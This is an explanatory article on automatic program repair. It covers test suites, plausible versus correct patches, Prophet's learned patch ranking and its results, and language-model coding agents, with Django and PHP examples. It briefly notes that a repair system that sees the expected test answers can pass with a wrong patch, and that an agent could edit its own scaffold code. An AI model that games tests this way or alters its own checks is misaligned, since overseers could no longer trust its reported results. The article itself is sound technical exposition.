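# Automatic Patch Generation and the Risks of Self-Modifying Code

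## Bugs, patches and tests

Automatic patch generation, or automatic program repair, means fixing software bugs with a computer program instead of a human programmer. Early systems, around 2010, tried more or less random edits and kept whatever passed the program's tests. The field turned to learning in 2016 with Prophet, which Long and Rinard presented in *Automatic Patch Generation by Learning Correct Code*. Prophet ranks possible fixes with a statistical model of correct code learned from past human fixes. Large language models have since taken over much of the field. *A Survey of LLM-based Software Repair* (Yang, Cai and colleagues, 2025) covers 66 repair systems that rely on them.

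Research on automatic patch generation studies how machines learn to repair code. It also raises the question of what changes when the code is their own, since anyone with a program that repairs other programs can try running it on itself. Both topics require a way to tell whether a change to a program is good. In practice, people nearly always use a set of tests for this, so it helps to know exactly how much a test can show.

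A bug is a fault that makes a program behave differently from how its programmers intended. The program might crash, return a wrong answer or let an attacker in. A patch is a change to a program's code, usually meant to fix a bug. The word comes from paper tape and punched cards, where customers cut out the faulty section and patched in a replacement. Many bugs are known but not yet fixed. *Automatic Patch Generation Learned from Human-Written Patches* (Kim, Nam and colleagues, 2013) reports that Windows 2000 went on sale with more than 63,000 known bugs, largely because there weren't enough people to fix them.

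A patch can also break something that worked before, which is called a regression. Programmers guard against regressions with a test suite, a set of inputs with expected outputs that they run again after every edit. In repair work, at least one test fails on the unpatched program and so exposes the bug. The other tests already pass and are used to catch regressions.

In *GenProg*, Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues use an example to show why a repair system needs tests for normal behavior as well as tests that expose the bug. A small web server did not check the length a visitor declared for an incoming message, so an attacker could declare a negative length and crash the server or take it over. One test exposes the bug by sending such a message and checking whether the server is still running. A server that ignores every request would also pass that test, so the suite needs a second test that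 fetches an ordinary page and compares it with the expected copy.

### A function that averages a list

A smaller example shows the whole process. Here is a function, in the programming language Python, that averages a list of numbers:

```
1  def average(numbers):
2      total = 0
3      for n in numbers:
4          total = total + n
5      return total / len(numbers)
```

Line 5 divides the total by the number of items. If the list is empty, the program divides by zero and crashes. Suppose the programmers want 0 for an empty list and have only two tests. The first expects 0 for the empty list, and the second expects 3 for the list 2, 4. The unpatched function fails the first test and passes the second.

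Most repair systems use a generate-and-validate approach, proposing many candidate patches and running the tests on each. *On the Effectiveness of Code Representation in Deep Learning-Based Automated Patch Correctness* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) divides repair into localisation, generation and validation phases.

Fault localisation ranks the places in a program by how likely they are to contain the bug. A simple method compares the lines that run during failing tests with the lines that run during passing ones. Kim and colleagues gave a statement a score of 1.0 if only failing tests reach it, 0.1 if both kinds of test reach it, and 0 otherwise, and the score determined how often their system edited that statement. In the averaging function, the failing test, an empty list, runs lines 2, 3 and 5 but not line 4, because there is nothing to add up. The passing test, the list 2, 4, runs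 all four. Line 4 therefore scores 0 and the others score 0.1 each, so the method rules out one line but cannot rank the other three. It worked better on the web server. In a simplified listing of the server's code, the attack ran five lines that an ordinary page request did not, and the bug was among them.

Some experiments skip localisation by giving the system the bug's location. Dai, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Experimental Settings in LLM-Based Program Repair*, compared ten experimental set-ups from seven studies and found that five supplied the location outright, while in three the system had to find it by exploring the code. They chose this small sample for variety, so the proportions are weak evidence about the field as a whole. A system that starts from the right line has a much easier task than one that starts from a whole project, so success rates on the same collection of bugs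 may not be comparable.

The search space is the set of all candidate patches that a system can propose. A system that can only insert one line before line 5, of the form "if the list has fewer than k items, return 0", with k from 1 to 100, has a search space of 100 candidates. The 98 candidates with k of 3 or more fail the test on 2, 4, and only one of the other two is correct. Real search spaces are far bigger, and a smaller share of the patches that pass the tests are correct. Long and Rinard (2016), in *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation*, found that a space typically holds at most one correct patch per bug and many more wrong ones that pass every test.

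### Plausible and correct

The table shows what the averaging function returns on three inputs after each of five candidate patches, including the two survivors. The test suite covers only the empty list and the list 2, 4.

| Line inserted before line 5 | Empty list | 2, 4 | 5 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| `if len(numbers) < 3: return 0` | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| `if len(numbers) < 2: return 0` | 0 | 3 | 0 |
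| `return 3 if numbers else 0` | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| `if len(numbers) == 0: return 0` | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| `if total == 0: return 0` | 0 | 3 | 5 |

The top candidate fails a test and is eliminated. The other four are plausible patches, meaning that they pass every test in the suite, whether or not they are correct. The patch that returns 0 for any list shorter than two is wrong for a list containing only 5, whose average is 5. The one below it returns 3 for every non-empty list instead of computing the average.

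A correct patch makes the program do what its programmers intended on all relevant inputs, tested or not. The patches in the last two rows are both correct, although they look different. A list that adds up to 0, such as −1 and 1, also has an average of 0, so the check on the total never gives a wrong answer. Researchers use the term test overfitting for producing patches that pass the available tests but fail on other inputs.

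The programmers' intention is not written anywhere in the function. Someone doing statistics might well prefer an error message for an empty list, because it has no average, and for that person every patch in the table is wrong. The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* makes the general point that nobody ever proves a program correct, only that it conforms to a specification, which may itself be mistaken or incomplete. Researchers still need a criterion they can apply, so Zhang and colleagues count a plausible patch as correct if it behaves the same as the patch written by the project's own developer. This is a sensible stand-in, although developers make mistakes too.

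### What passing a test proves

Tests work as a check in one direction. Call a test sound if its expected output is what the programmers really want. A correct patch passes every sound test, so if a patch fails one, it is wrong and that is the end of the matter. Passing settles much less, as the table shows. (With unsound tests even the failures mean little. Had someone typed 4 as the expected average of 2 and 4, the suite would have rejected both correct patches.)

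Dijkstra (1970) argued in *Notes on Structured Programming* that testing can show that bugs are present but never that they are absent. His example was a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit numbers, in a computer at his university. Checking every possible pair of numbers would have meant 2<sup>54</sup> multiplications, which at some tens of microseconds each would have taken more than 10,000 years.

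Faster computers have not made it practical to test every input. A list of two 32-bit integers can take 2<sup>64</sup> different values, about a thousand times as many as the multiplier's inputs. A computer that checked a billion lists every second would need nearly 600 years to check the two-item lists alone.

Dijkstra's line has exceptions, and *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* lists some. If a function has only a few possible inputs, a programmer can test them all. A programmer can also split the inputs into classes, prove that a function that is right for one member of a class is right for every member, and then test one from each. For example, someone who proved that the averaging function treats all one-item lists alike would need only the test on 5 to cover them. But that proof requires reasoning about the inside of the function, as Dijkstra recommended, and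 a test suite alone doesn't provide it.

Adding tests removes some wrong patches, but others remain no matter how many tests programmers add. A third test, on the list containing only 5, would reject both of the wrong patches that survived in the table. But a patch that returns 0 for every list except those with one or two items would still pass, and it is wrong on the list 1, 2, 3.

Even a large test suite may barely check the code that contains the bug. Long and Rinard describe a fault in the interpreter for PHP, a language common on websites. The interpreter reports an error when a PHP program reads past the end of a piece of text, but it did so even when the program was only checking whether anything was there. Of the suite's 6,957 tests, one exposed the bug and the rest guarded against regressions. The correct patch only adds a condition to the error report. Another patch makes the function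 return early, before it stores its result. That patch is wrong, but it passed all 6,957 tests because the one test that exposed the bug never checked the stored result.

Some tests accept wrong patches because they don't check the program's output. Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, re-examined the published results of three early repair systems and found that some of the acceptance tests checked only the exit code, the number a program returns to signal whether it finished normally. Such a test would pass a patch that made the averaging function return 7 for every list.

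Dai and colleagues distinguish tests whose results go back to the repair system while it works, so that it can try again, from tests that stay hidden until the end. A system that sees the expected answers can, by accident or otherwise, pass with something like the patch that returns 3. Hidden tests are harder to pass that way, so passing them is stronger evidence that a patch is correct, but they too cover only the inputs that someone thought of. The evaluator is whatever decides which changes stay, whether that is visible tests, hidden tests, a proof checker or a person.

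### From random edits to coding agents

GenProg was the best-known repair system before the field adopted machine learning. It deletes a statement, inserts a copy of another one after it, or swaps the two, choosing at random, and it never writes new code. Le Goues and colleagues assumed that a program that gets something wrong in one place probably gets it right somewhere else. GenProg could fix the web server because another function already checked the length, and it copied that check. It would fail on the averaging function alone, since the only return statement there divides by zero.

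GenProg also scores its candidates by the tests they pass and breeds new ones from the best. Qi and colleagues pointed out that this helps little when only one test exposes the bug, because the unpatched program already passes all the others, so a candidate can get closer to a fix without scoring higher. Kim and colleagues instead wrote ten repair templates by hand after inspecting 62,656 human patches. One template adds a check that an object exists before the program uses it. Their system found patches that passed the tests for 27 of 119 bugs, compared with 16 for GenProg.

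The newer systems use a language model, a program that predicts how a text continues and can therefore write code. Its behaviour depends on its weights, which are numbers learned in training that do not change in ordinary use. The model itself only produces text. The scaffold, which some authors call the harness, is the ordinary code, prompts and tools around the model. It passes files to the model, runs the commands the model writes, and feeds the results back.

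A coding agent is a language model that reads, edits and runs code in a loop. Usage varies a little. *Understanding Automated Program Repair Agents Through the Lens of Traceability* (2025) applies the term to autonomous systems that carry out multi-step programming work. Yang and colleagues call a system "agentic" only if the model decides what to do next, and "procedural" if its designers have fixed the sequence of steps. *DEIA* (2026), a paper on repairing crashes in phone apps, describes a general shift from producing single patches to exploring a whole project, running tools and revising based on the results.

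Given the averaging function, a coding agent would probably run the two tests, read the error about dividing by zero, add a check for the empty list before line 5 and run the tests again. This is still generate-and-validate, but with a few targeted patches where GenProg would have tried many random ones. The agent's patch may well handle a one-item list correctly, but the two tests would not catch the error if it didn't.

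An agent's performance depends on its scaffold as well as its model, so Dai and colleagues treat a repair score as a measure of the complete system unless an experiment has varied one part and held the rest fixed. The scaffold is ordinary source code, so an agent with access to its files can edit them just as it would edit the averaging function. The model's weights are a long table of numbers with no readable lines to correct, and changing them usefully generally requires more training.

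## How Prophet learned to recognise correct code

Often several patches pass every test, and a repair system cannot use the tests to choose among them. Most early systems kept the first patch that passed, so their choice depended heavily on the order in which they tried the candidates. GenProg's order was largely random. Prophet learns its order from past fixes by human programmers.

Prophet's approach can only work if correct code in different programs has something in common. Long and Rinard hypothesise that successful human patches share certain characteristics across applications, and that a system that extracts those characteristics can identify correct patches even in programs it was not trained on.

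### Where the candidates come from

Prophet searches the same space of candidate patches as SPR, an older system that Long and Rinard presented in *Staged Program Repair with Condition Synthesis* (2015). The two systems differ only in the order they test the candidates in, which makes SPR a good baseline.

Both start by ranking the program's statements, putting those that run in more of the failing tests first. Ties go to the statement that runs in fewer of the passing tests, then to the one that runs later in the failing tests. In the averaging function of the previous section, a simpler score could not separate lines 2, 3 and 5. The last rule would put line 5, where the division happens, at the top.

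The systems then take the 200 highest-ranked statements and change them one at a time. *Automatic Patch Generation via Learning from Successful Human Patches* (Long, 2018) lists seven kinds of change. Four involve a condition. A patch can tighten the condition of an existing if-statement, loosen it, wrap a statement in a new "if", or insert a new "if" that leaves the function or a loop, or jumps elsewhere in the code. The other three insert a line that initialises memory, swap one variable, constant or function for another, or copy an existing statement and make such a swap in the copy.

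A patch's condition might compare any variable with any value, which could produce an enormous number of candidates. Prophet therefore ranks partial patches that specify only the location and the variable to check. It completes each patch only when it is due to be tested.

In a C version of the averaging function, the variable `count` holds the length of the list. One half-finished patch inserts "if (some condition on `count`) return 0" just before the division. Prophet runs the failing test with the condition forced to true or false, trying up to 11 patterns of these values to see whether any gives the right output. Here "true" does, and Prophet records that `count` was 0 at that moment. It then runs the passing test with the condition forced to false, so that the program behaves as before, and records that `count` was 2. Finally, it looks for a real condition that fits these records, mainly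 considering conditions that test whether `count` equals, or does not equal, a value seen in the runs.

Two conditions fit, and the patches they produce both pass the two tests. The condition `count == 0` gives a correct patch, while `count != 2` gives a function that returns 0 for every list without exactly two items. Prophet's learned model can't rank one above the other, because it scored the half-finished patch once, before either condition existed.

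The forced runs save a lot of work. According to Long, fewer than 1% of the half-finished patches reach the search for a real condition.

SPR uses seven hand-written rules, which Long describes as highly tuned, to decide which patches to test first. It starts with patches that only change the condition of an existing if-statement. Next it tries patches that insert an if-statement at the start of a block of code, then patches that wrap an existing statement in an "if", and so on down to replacements in the middle of a block. Prophet replaces these rules with a statistical model.

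### What the model looks at

For every candidate patch, Prophet computes the answers to 3,515 yes-or-no questions, called features in machine learning, about how the patch relates to the surrounding code. This code consists of the patched statement and up to three statements on either side in the same block.

Of these, 455 concern the kind of change and the kinds of statement nearby. One indicates whether the patch puts a condition on a statement that calls a function. Another indicates whether the patch inserts a "return" or a jump with an assignment among the next three statements.

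The remaining 3,060 features concern values, meaning variables and constants. Prophet has a list of about thirty roles that a value can play, such as function argument, divisor, target of an assignment, global variable (available to the whole program) or variable local to one function. For each value in the new code, Prophet notes its roles there and its roles in the old code nearby. Each combination of an old role, a new role and the old code's position relative to the patch is one feature. For example, one feature covers a variable that the patch checks in a condition and that one of the next three statements passes to a function.

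Prophet's features describe the roles of variables and leave out their names, because roles carry over between programs. A variable that holds a length might be `len` in one program and `size` in another, so a model that learned about `len` would be little use in the second. Long told MIT News, in *Recognizing correct code*, that correct patches tend to have good connections with the code they go into, while patches with disconnected or redundant logic are less likely to succeed.

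### Scoring a patch

Prophet combines the features with the ranking of locations in one formula. The probability that a given candidate is the correct patch is

P = (1/Z) × (1 − β)<sup>r</sup> × e<sup>φ·θ</sup>

Here r is the rank of the patched statement in the fault localisation, and β is a constant, which Long and Rinard set to 0.02 by experiment. φ is a list of 3,515 ones and zeros that records which features the patch has, and θ is a list of 3,515 learned weights, one per feature. The product φ·θ is the patch's feature score, the sum of the weights of the features it has. Z is the number that makes the probabilities of all the candidates add up to 1. It is the same for every candidate, so Prophet can ignore it when sorting them.

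The first factor shrinks by 2% with each step down the list of locations, so it halves about every 34 places. At rank 200, the last location that Prophet considers, it is about 1/56 of its value at rank 1 (0.98<sup>199</sup> ≈ 0.018). To match a patch at rank 1, a patch at rank 200 needs a feature score higher by the natural logarithm of 56, or about 4.0.

That gap isn't enormous, since a patch can have many features. The location ranking therefore counts heavily, but a good enough patch can override it. This seems sensible because the evidence about locations is often crude.

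### Learning the weights

Long and Rinard collected 777 human fixes from eight open-source C projects. They went through a list of projects on the code-hosting site GitHub that had started before 2010 and had more than 2,000 revisions, and took the first eight that met their technical requirements. Subversion (a tool for tracking versions of files) contributed 240 of the fixes, PHP 187 and Python 114, while the image library libtiff contributed only 11.

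A script kept only the changes that repaired bugs and that Prophet could have produced itself. The model therefore learned about correct code only from small fixes, each belonging to one of the seven kinds.

Four of the eight projects (libtiff, PHP, Python and the network analyser Wireshark) also supplied bugs for the evaluation. For each of these, Long and Rinard trained a separate model that left out the project's own fixes. The model used to repair PHP, for example, was trained on the 590 fixes from the other seven projects. Otherwise, a good result on PHP might only have shown that its programmers write similar fixes.

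The training method is maximum likelihood, which means choosing the weights that make the observed data as probable as possible. For each past fix, Prophet generates the other patches it could have made in the same block, within three statements of the real one. It then computes

C = e<sup>score of the human patch</sup> ÷ the sum of e<sup>score</sup> over all the candidates there, including the human patch

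For each fix, Prophet's model gives a probability, C, to the patch that the human chose. Training raises the sum of the logarithms of C over all the fixes.

Suppose the only feature is whether a candidate patch checks a variable that nearby code passes to a function. There are ten past fixes with four candidates each, and exactly one candidate in each set has the feature. In eight of the ten, that candidate is the human's patch. If the feature has a weight of 0, all four candidates score the same and each gets a probability of 1/4. Raising the weight makes the eight fixes more probable and the other two less so. The best compromise is a weight of about 2.5, which gives the candidate with the feature a probability of 0.8, matching its share of the fixes. In Prophet's formula, a weight of 2.5 would also make up for about 120 places in the ranking of locations.

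A model with 3,515 weights and fewer than 800 examples could easily fit accidental patterns in the data. To guard against this, Prophet applies a small penalty to large weights and holds back 15% of the fixes from training. It checks how many candidates outscore the human patch on those fixes, and stops training when that measure has not improved for 200 rounds.

The whole process takes less than two hours because Prophet never compiles or runs the training programs. This also lets it learn from projects that have no useful tests or that won't build on the researchers' machines. However, training treats every alternative to the human patch as wrong. If the averaging function were in the training set and its programmer had checked the length, the equally correct check on the total would count as a mistake.

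Long and Rinard also looked at which features had large weights. Three of the strongest in favour of a patch were checking a value that nearby code passes to a function, checking a pointer (the address of something in memory) that nearby code follows, and checking a value that nearby code has just changed. Their explanation is that many bugs come from failing to check something before using it. Both correct patches for the averaging function fit the pattern, since line 5 passes the list to `len` and the loop has just changed the total. Prophet scored a patch lower for checking a global variable, changing a variable that nearby code also changes, or adding a call to a function that nearby code already calls.

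### A bug in PHP

The previous section mentioned a fault in the PHP interpreter, which complained about reading past the end of a piece of text even when a program only wanted to know whether anything was there. The original report, PHP's *isset() and empty() produce apparently spurious runtime error* (2011), came from a user whose program asked whether a nested item existed and got a runtime error. Stripped to its outline, the faulty code looks like this:

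```
if (offset is outside the string) {
    report_error("Uninitialized string offset");
    value = "";
} else {
    value = the character at that offset;
}
result = value;
return;
```

The function also receives a number, `type`, which is 3 when the program is only checking whether something exists. The correct patch puts `if (type != 3)` in front of the error report, and PHP's developers made this change.

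Prophet's search space for this bug contains 81,412 candidates, counting each half-finished patch once, and only one of them is correct. The failing test runs the error report and the passing tests rarely do, so localisation ranks the right statement high. One half-finished patch wraps this statement in a condition on `type`. It scores higher because it puts an "if" around a function call and checks an argument of the surrounding function, which are both common features of the training fixes. Prophet ranks it 1,365th, in the top 2%. When Prophet reaches this patch, the forced runs lead to the condition `type != 3`, and the completed patch is the first to pass all 6,957 tests.

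SPR ranks the same patch 7,191st, because its rules put every change to an existing condition ahead of every new "if" around a statement. SPR found no passing patch for this bug in 12 hours. Ordering by localisation alone, without SPR's hand-written rules, ranks the patch slightly higher, at 6,784th.

Prophet still ranked 1,364 candidates ahead of the correct patch, and the tests had to eliminate them. The model only has to rank the correct patch above the wrong patches that would also pass the tests.

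One such patch is the early return from the previous section, which inserts `if (type == 3) return;` before the error report. (The paper prints the opposite condition, but that version would leave the bug in place, so Long and Rinard presumably meant this one.) PHP's own test for the bug, in Debian's copy of bug53971.phpt, is only a few lines long. It sets a variable to an empty string and checks only that an existence test on `$s[0][0]` returns false.

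The model ranks this patch below the correct one because the patch inserts a "return" before an assignment in the same block, which human fixes seldom do. That assignment sets `value`, but the patch is wrong because it returns before the function sets `result`, further down and outside the block. The model therefore ranks the patches correctly by using a pattern that usually accompanies such faults. Its features don't represent the rule that this function must always store a result.

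### Results on 69 bugs

Long and Rinard tested Prophet on 69 bugs from eight C programs of 62,000 to 2.8 million lines. The collection had 105 entries, but they found that 36 were deliberate changes to what a program does. Prophet and SPR had 12 hours per bug. Long and Rinard then read each passing patch and counted it as correct if it did the same as the developers' later fix.

The table also includes three older systems, GenProg, AE and Kali. AE makes the same kinds of edit as GenProg but searches in a fixed order, and Kali can only remove functionality. Runs of all three stopped at the first passing patch, so two of the columns have the same values for them.

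| System | Bugs with a passing patch | Correct patch found | First passing patch correct | First passing patch wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prophet | 39 | 18 | 15 | 24 |
| SPR | 38 | 16 | 11 | 27 |
| Kali | 25 | 2 | 2 | 23 |
| AE | 25 | 2 | 2 | 23 |
| GenProg | 16 | 1 | 1 | 15 |

The search space held a correct patch for only 19 of the 69 bugs. Prophet did well on these, finding a correct patch for 18, and for 15 the correct patch was the first to pass the tests. But it produced a passing patch for 39 bugs in all, and the first one was wrong for 24 of them, so someone who always accepted Prophet's first passing patch would have installed more wrong patches than correct ones.

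MIT News reported that Prophet fixes ten times as many errors as its predecessors, which is fair if the predecessors are GenProg, AE and Kali. But SPR had already raised the number of bugs fixed from one or two to 11 without learning. Most of that increase came from the search space, since GenProg and AE cannot generate the correct patch for 17 of the 19 bugs. Learning accounts for the further increase from 11 to 15.

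Prophet succeeded on every bug where SPR did, and on four more. Four bugs are weak evidence by themselves that Prophet is better. If the two systems were equally likely to succeed on any bug where only one did, the same system would succeed on all four about one time in eight.

### What the learning added

Long and Rinard tested which parts of the model mattered by rerunning the search with some of them switched off or replaced. Each variant searched the same candidates in a different order. The last column gives the average position of the first correct patch, as a share of the search space, over the 19 bugs that have one.

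| Order of testing | Correct patch found | First passing patch correct | Average position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 14 | 7 | top 41.8% |
| Fault localisation only | 15 | 8 | top 20.7% |
| SPR's rules | 16 | 11 | top 17.5% |
| Prophet, kind-of-change features only | 18 | 10 | top 12.2% |
| Prophet, value features only | 18 | 13 | top 12.3% |
| Prophet, different training objective | 17 | 13 | top 17.0% |
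| Prophet | 18 | 15 | top 11.5% |

The full model produced about twice as many correct first answers as a random order (from a single random run) or localisation alone. This is much better evidence that the learning helped than the comparison with SPR, because SPR's designers had already put a lot of thought into their rules.

The two halves of the feature set give almost the same average position, but the value features lead to three more correct first answers. Long and Rinard report that a search space often contains several passing patches that check different variables in nearly the same place. Since these patches all add a condition, favouring that kind of change doesn't help to choose among them, but knowing how the surrounding code uses each variable does.

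The alternative training objective compares the human patch only with the highest-scoring wrong patch, while maximum likelihood compares it with all the candidates at once. The alternative did somewhat worse, and Long and Rinard think this is because its comparison is narrower.

A bug in libtiff illustrates the effect of the value features. The library gave a false warning about certain image files. Within 12 hours Prophet found 1,423 patches that passed the tests, and the first was correct. It exempts images with exactly two strips of data from the check. SPR's first passing patch added a condition that is never true, which disables the check entirely. In *Angelix*, a paper on a rival repair method, Mechtaev, Yi and Roychoudhury also found that many of SPR's passing patches delete functionality.

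Prophet's model tends to rank such patches low. One of the 36 deliberate changes that Long and Rinard set aside removed support for dates with two-digit years, and GenProg, AE and Kali all reproduced it by deleting the code. Prophet could have done the same, but it ranked the deletion low because few of the human patches it learned from only remove code.

Ranking made no difference for five of the 19 bugs, because every patch that passed their tests was correct. The case for learned ranking rests on the other 14, where the order of patches could matter. The first passing patch was correct for ten of these with Prophet, six with SPR and three with localisation alone.

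### Where the model runs out

The tests and the model depend on each other more than is clear from the totals. PHP has 8,471 tests, while no other program in the collection has more than 773. Prophet found passing patches for 17 PHP bugs, and the first one it found was correct for 10 of them. On the other seven programs, it found passing patches for 22 bugs, and the first was correct for 5. For Python, Wireshark and the web server lighttpd, Prophet found passing patches for 12 bugs, and none was correct.

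In another PHP bug, the interpreter marked a piece of data as free to delete while other variables might still be using it. The developers' fix makes a separate copy first. Prophet ranked wrong patches above the correct one because the tests were too weak to reject them and the model's features didn't help. One of these patches replaces the faulty line with a call to a different function. This prevents the premature deletion, but the program may never release the memory, and no test checks for that. Long notes that the model doesn't distinguish between the different function calls that affect this data. Dropping the names allows the model to work across projects, but it also removes most of the information about what a particular function does.

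Most of the 50 bugs outside the search space need larger changes. By Long's count, 34 of the 69 bugs require changing or inserting at least three statements. In one, PHP called the wrong function to turn a document into HTML text, and the developers rewrote the whole block. Better ranking could not have found that patch, because it was not among the candidates.

A larger search space can contain more correct patches, so Long tried 16 sizes, with more locations, more kinds of comparison and more elaborate replacements. The largest was more than twelve times the size of the standard one and contained correct patches for 24 bugs instead of 19. But the number of bugs for which Prophet's first passing patch was correct fell from 15 to 6. For 11 of the 24, a wrong patch passed the tests before Prophet reached the correct one, and for the other seven it ran out of time. Outside PHP, the searches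 typically found hundreds of passing patches per bug, of which on average fewer than two were correct. With so many wrong patches passing the tests, Prophet's learned order wasn't accurate enough to benefit from the larger space.

### How universal the properties are

Rinard told MIT News that the work had revealed "universal properties of correct code", which could be learned from one set of applications and used on another. He added that recognising correct code would have enormous implications for all of software engineering.

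The experiments support a modest version of this. Prophet's weights for each program came only from other programs, yet they ranked candidate patches much better than localisation alone. The list of strong features gives a fair idea of what carries over between projects. Programmers often forget to check a value before they use it, and the repair usually involves checking it.

There is less evidence that such habits are universal. All the training and test programs were open-source Linux command-line programs written in C, and Long and Rinard say the hypothesis remains open for broader classes of software. After reusing the learning method in Genesis, a repair system for Java, Long concluded in his thesis that universal properties exist regardless of programming language. But Genesis had its own list of roles and learned from Java patches, so its success shows that the method works in both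 languages but doesn't establish that the same properties hold in both.

The model learned to distinguish a small human fix from other small changes that someone could have made at the same place, so "correct code" is also a generous description of what it recognises. Correctness depends on what the programmers intended, which none of the 3,515 features records. In the averaging example, one programmer wanted 0 for an empty list, but another might want an error message. Prophet would give the same patch the same score in both cases, and only the tests could distinguish them.

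Without a formal specification, Prophet cannot guarantee that a patch is correct, so Long suggests in his thesis that human developers review its patches as they would a colleague's. He estimated that a developer who read up to ten of Prophet's patches for each of the 24 bugs, stopping at the first correct one, would read 84 patches and find correct fixes for 16 bugs. If the same patches were in random order, the developer would read about 126 and find correct fixes for 12 or 13 bugs.

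## How language models write patches

Most of the bugs that Prophet could not fix needed patches outside its search space. A language model writes a patch as text instead of choosing from a fixed list of candidates. Because it can write any text, its search space contains every possible patch, including many that do not compile.

The model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next, given all the text so far, and the software running the model picks one of the likelier ones. The probability of a whole patch is the product of these steps:

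P(patch) = P(t<sub>1</sub> | context) × P(t<sub>2</sub> | context, t<sub>1</sub>) × … × P(t<sub>n</sub> | context, t<sub>1</sub>, …, t<sub>n−1</sub>)

Here t<sub>1</sub> to t<sub>n</sub> are the tokens of the patch, and the context is the text the scaffold has supplied, such as the bug report, the code and the results of earlier tests.

Prophet did not consider a patch's exact condition when scoring it, so it could not rank `count == 0` above `count != 2` in the averaging function. A language model assigns a probability to the whole patch, including the condition. Programmers often check for an empty list before dividing, and hardly ever return 0 for every list that doesn't have exactly two items, so a model trained on their code will give the first condition a much higher probability.

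Prophet also doesn't use names, while a language model can use the function's name, `average`, along with any comments and a bug report in plain English. If the person who reported the bug asked for an error message when the list is empty, the model can write one.

| | Prophet | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Source of candidates | Seven kinds of change, at up to 200 statements | Text written one token at a time |
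| Ranking | Location rank and feature score | Probability of the text, sometimes followed by a comparison of several attempts |
| Checking | Test suite | Test suite, often with the results fed back for another try |
| Knowledge of correct code | 3,515 weights, one per readable feature | Billions of weights with no individual meaning |

Language models are harder to inspect than Long and Rinard's patch generator. Long and Rinard could look up the weight their system gave to checking a value before using it and see that it was large. A language model may well have learned the same pattern, but no single weight represents it, so people mostly judge the model by the patches it writes.

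A language model can in principle write any patch, but it writes only one or a handful, so it may never produce a correct patch that it assigns a low probability. Prophet, by contrast, could work through its 81,412 candidates for the PHP bug in order.

### Learned repair after Prophet

Several methods that came between Prophet and today's coding agents are now mainly of historical interest. One was Genesis, the Java system in Long's thesis. Prophet learned to rank patches, but people had written its seven kinds of change by hand. Genesis learned the kinds of change as well.

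As Long describes it, Genesis takes pairs of code from before and after a human fix and generalises several pairs into one template. The template keeps what the fixes share and leaves gaps where they differ. For example, if three past fixes each wrap a different call in a check that an object exists, the template can wrap any call in such a check. Broader templates cover more bugs but produce more candidates to test. Genesis therefore treats the choice of templates as an optimisation problem, looking for a set that covers many past fixes without making the search too large.

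Other researchers used neural networks to produce the fix directly. *Multi²Fixer* (Hu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) sorts the earlier networks into two main types. Some treated repair as translation from buggy code to fixed code. In others, the system masked the suspicious line and the network wrote a replacement based on the code on either side. With line 5 of the averaging function masked, the network might write `return total / len(numbers) if numbers else 0`. According to Hu and colleagues, both types depended on large amounts of training data and generalised poorly to real projects.

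Larger language models needed little or no special training for repair, and researchers began to use them through conversation. ChatRepair asks a model for a patch, runs the tests, and sends back any failures with a request to try again. According to *Better Understanding, Better Fixes?* (Cai, Liu and colleagues, 2026), it fixed 162 of 337 bugs from Defects4J, a standard collection of Java bugs. But Hu and colleagues note that ChatRepair's evaluation covered only bugs confined to one method. Nearly half of the 835 bugs in Defects4J need edits in several separate places, and success rates fall as the number of places grows.

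### One bug report, step by step

A coding agent extends the conversation by letting the model itself explore the project. A bug in Django, a Python toolkit for building websites, illustrates this. Django has a command that opens the database's own command-line program. A new program normally inherits the user's environment variables, which are settings such as the preferred language. Python's function for starting programs has an `env` argument that controls this. If `env` is `None`, the new program inherits the user's variables, and if it is a dictionary, the program gets only what the dictionary contains. For the PostgreSQL database, Django passed an empty dictionary, so the program started without any of the user's settings.

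An agent would begin with the bug report and a copy of the project. It usually has no test that exposes the bug, so it can't locate the fault by comparing failing and passing tests as Prophet does. Instead it searches the code for the name of the command and reads the files it finds. Hu and colleagues give their agent tools that list a project's files, show the outline of a class and display a single method. Another tool condenses the agent's notes, because a model can process only a limited amount of text at once. In Django, the search would lead to a shared function that gets the variables from the PostgreSQL code and passes them on.

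Next, the agent would write a short script to reproduce the bug, perhaps by printing the value of `env`. If the script prints an empty dictionary, the agent has confirmed the cause and can rerun the script later as a simple test. It can then change `env` to `env or None` in one of the two functions. Python treats an empty dictionary as false, so the new expression gives `None` when `env` is empty.

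Then the agent runs its script again, along with the project's existing tests. If something fails, the scaffold adds the error message to the context and the model writes another edit. Multi²Fixer repeats this with compiler errors until the patch compiles, then with test failures. The loop ends when the model signals that it has finished or when it reaches a limit on time or steps.

In *A Single Patch Is Not Enough* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), six repair systems each submitted a patch for this bug, and all six failed the hidden tests. Passing required changing both the PostgreSQL code and the shared function. Some patches changed only the PostgreSQL code, some changed only the shared function, and the rest added tests or comments without completing the fix. Either change alone would seem to restore PostgreSQL users' settings, so an agent that made one and saw its script print the right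 value would have little reason to continue.

Making several attempts at a bug and choosing among the patches can raise the chance of fixing it. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real Python bugs, the best of six systems solved 396, while 443 were solved by at least one of the six. The usual ways to choose are to run tests on each patch, ask a model to judge, or look for agreement between attempts. Judging a patch can be easier than writing one. GPT-3.5 failed to fix one Java bug in five rounds of self-correction, but it picked out the developers' patch when Hu and colleagues mixed that patch in with its failed attempts.

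PatchFusion, the method in *A Single Patch Is Not Enough*, breaks the attempted patches into small edits and looks for edits that recur. In the Django case, each of the two necessary edits appeared in three of the six patches, and PatchFusion combined them into a patch that passed. It solved 426 of the 500 bugs without running any tests to choose a patch. PatchFusion avoids tests partly because developers increasingly train repair models against them.

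### Training on code, fixes and tests

Training usually starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token in a very large amount of text and code. After each prediction, the training program adjusts the weights to make the actual next token more probable. Prophet's training also made human choices more probable, but it used one choice per bug fix, while pretraining uses every token. Public code comes with bug reports, discussions and past versions, so the training data includes many fixes.

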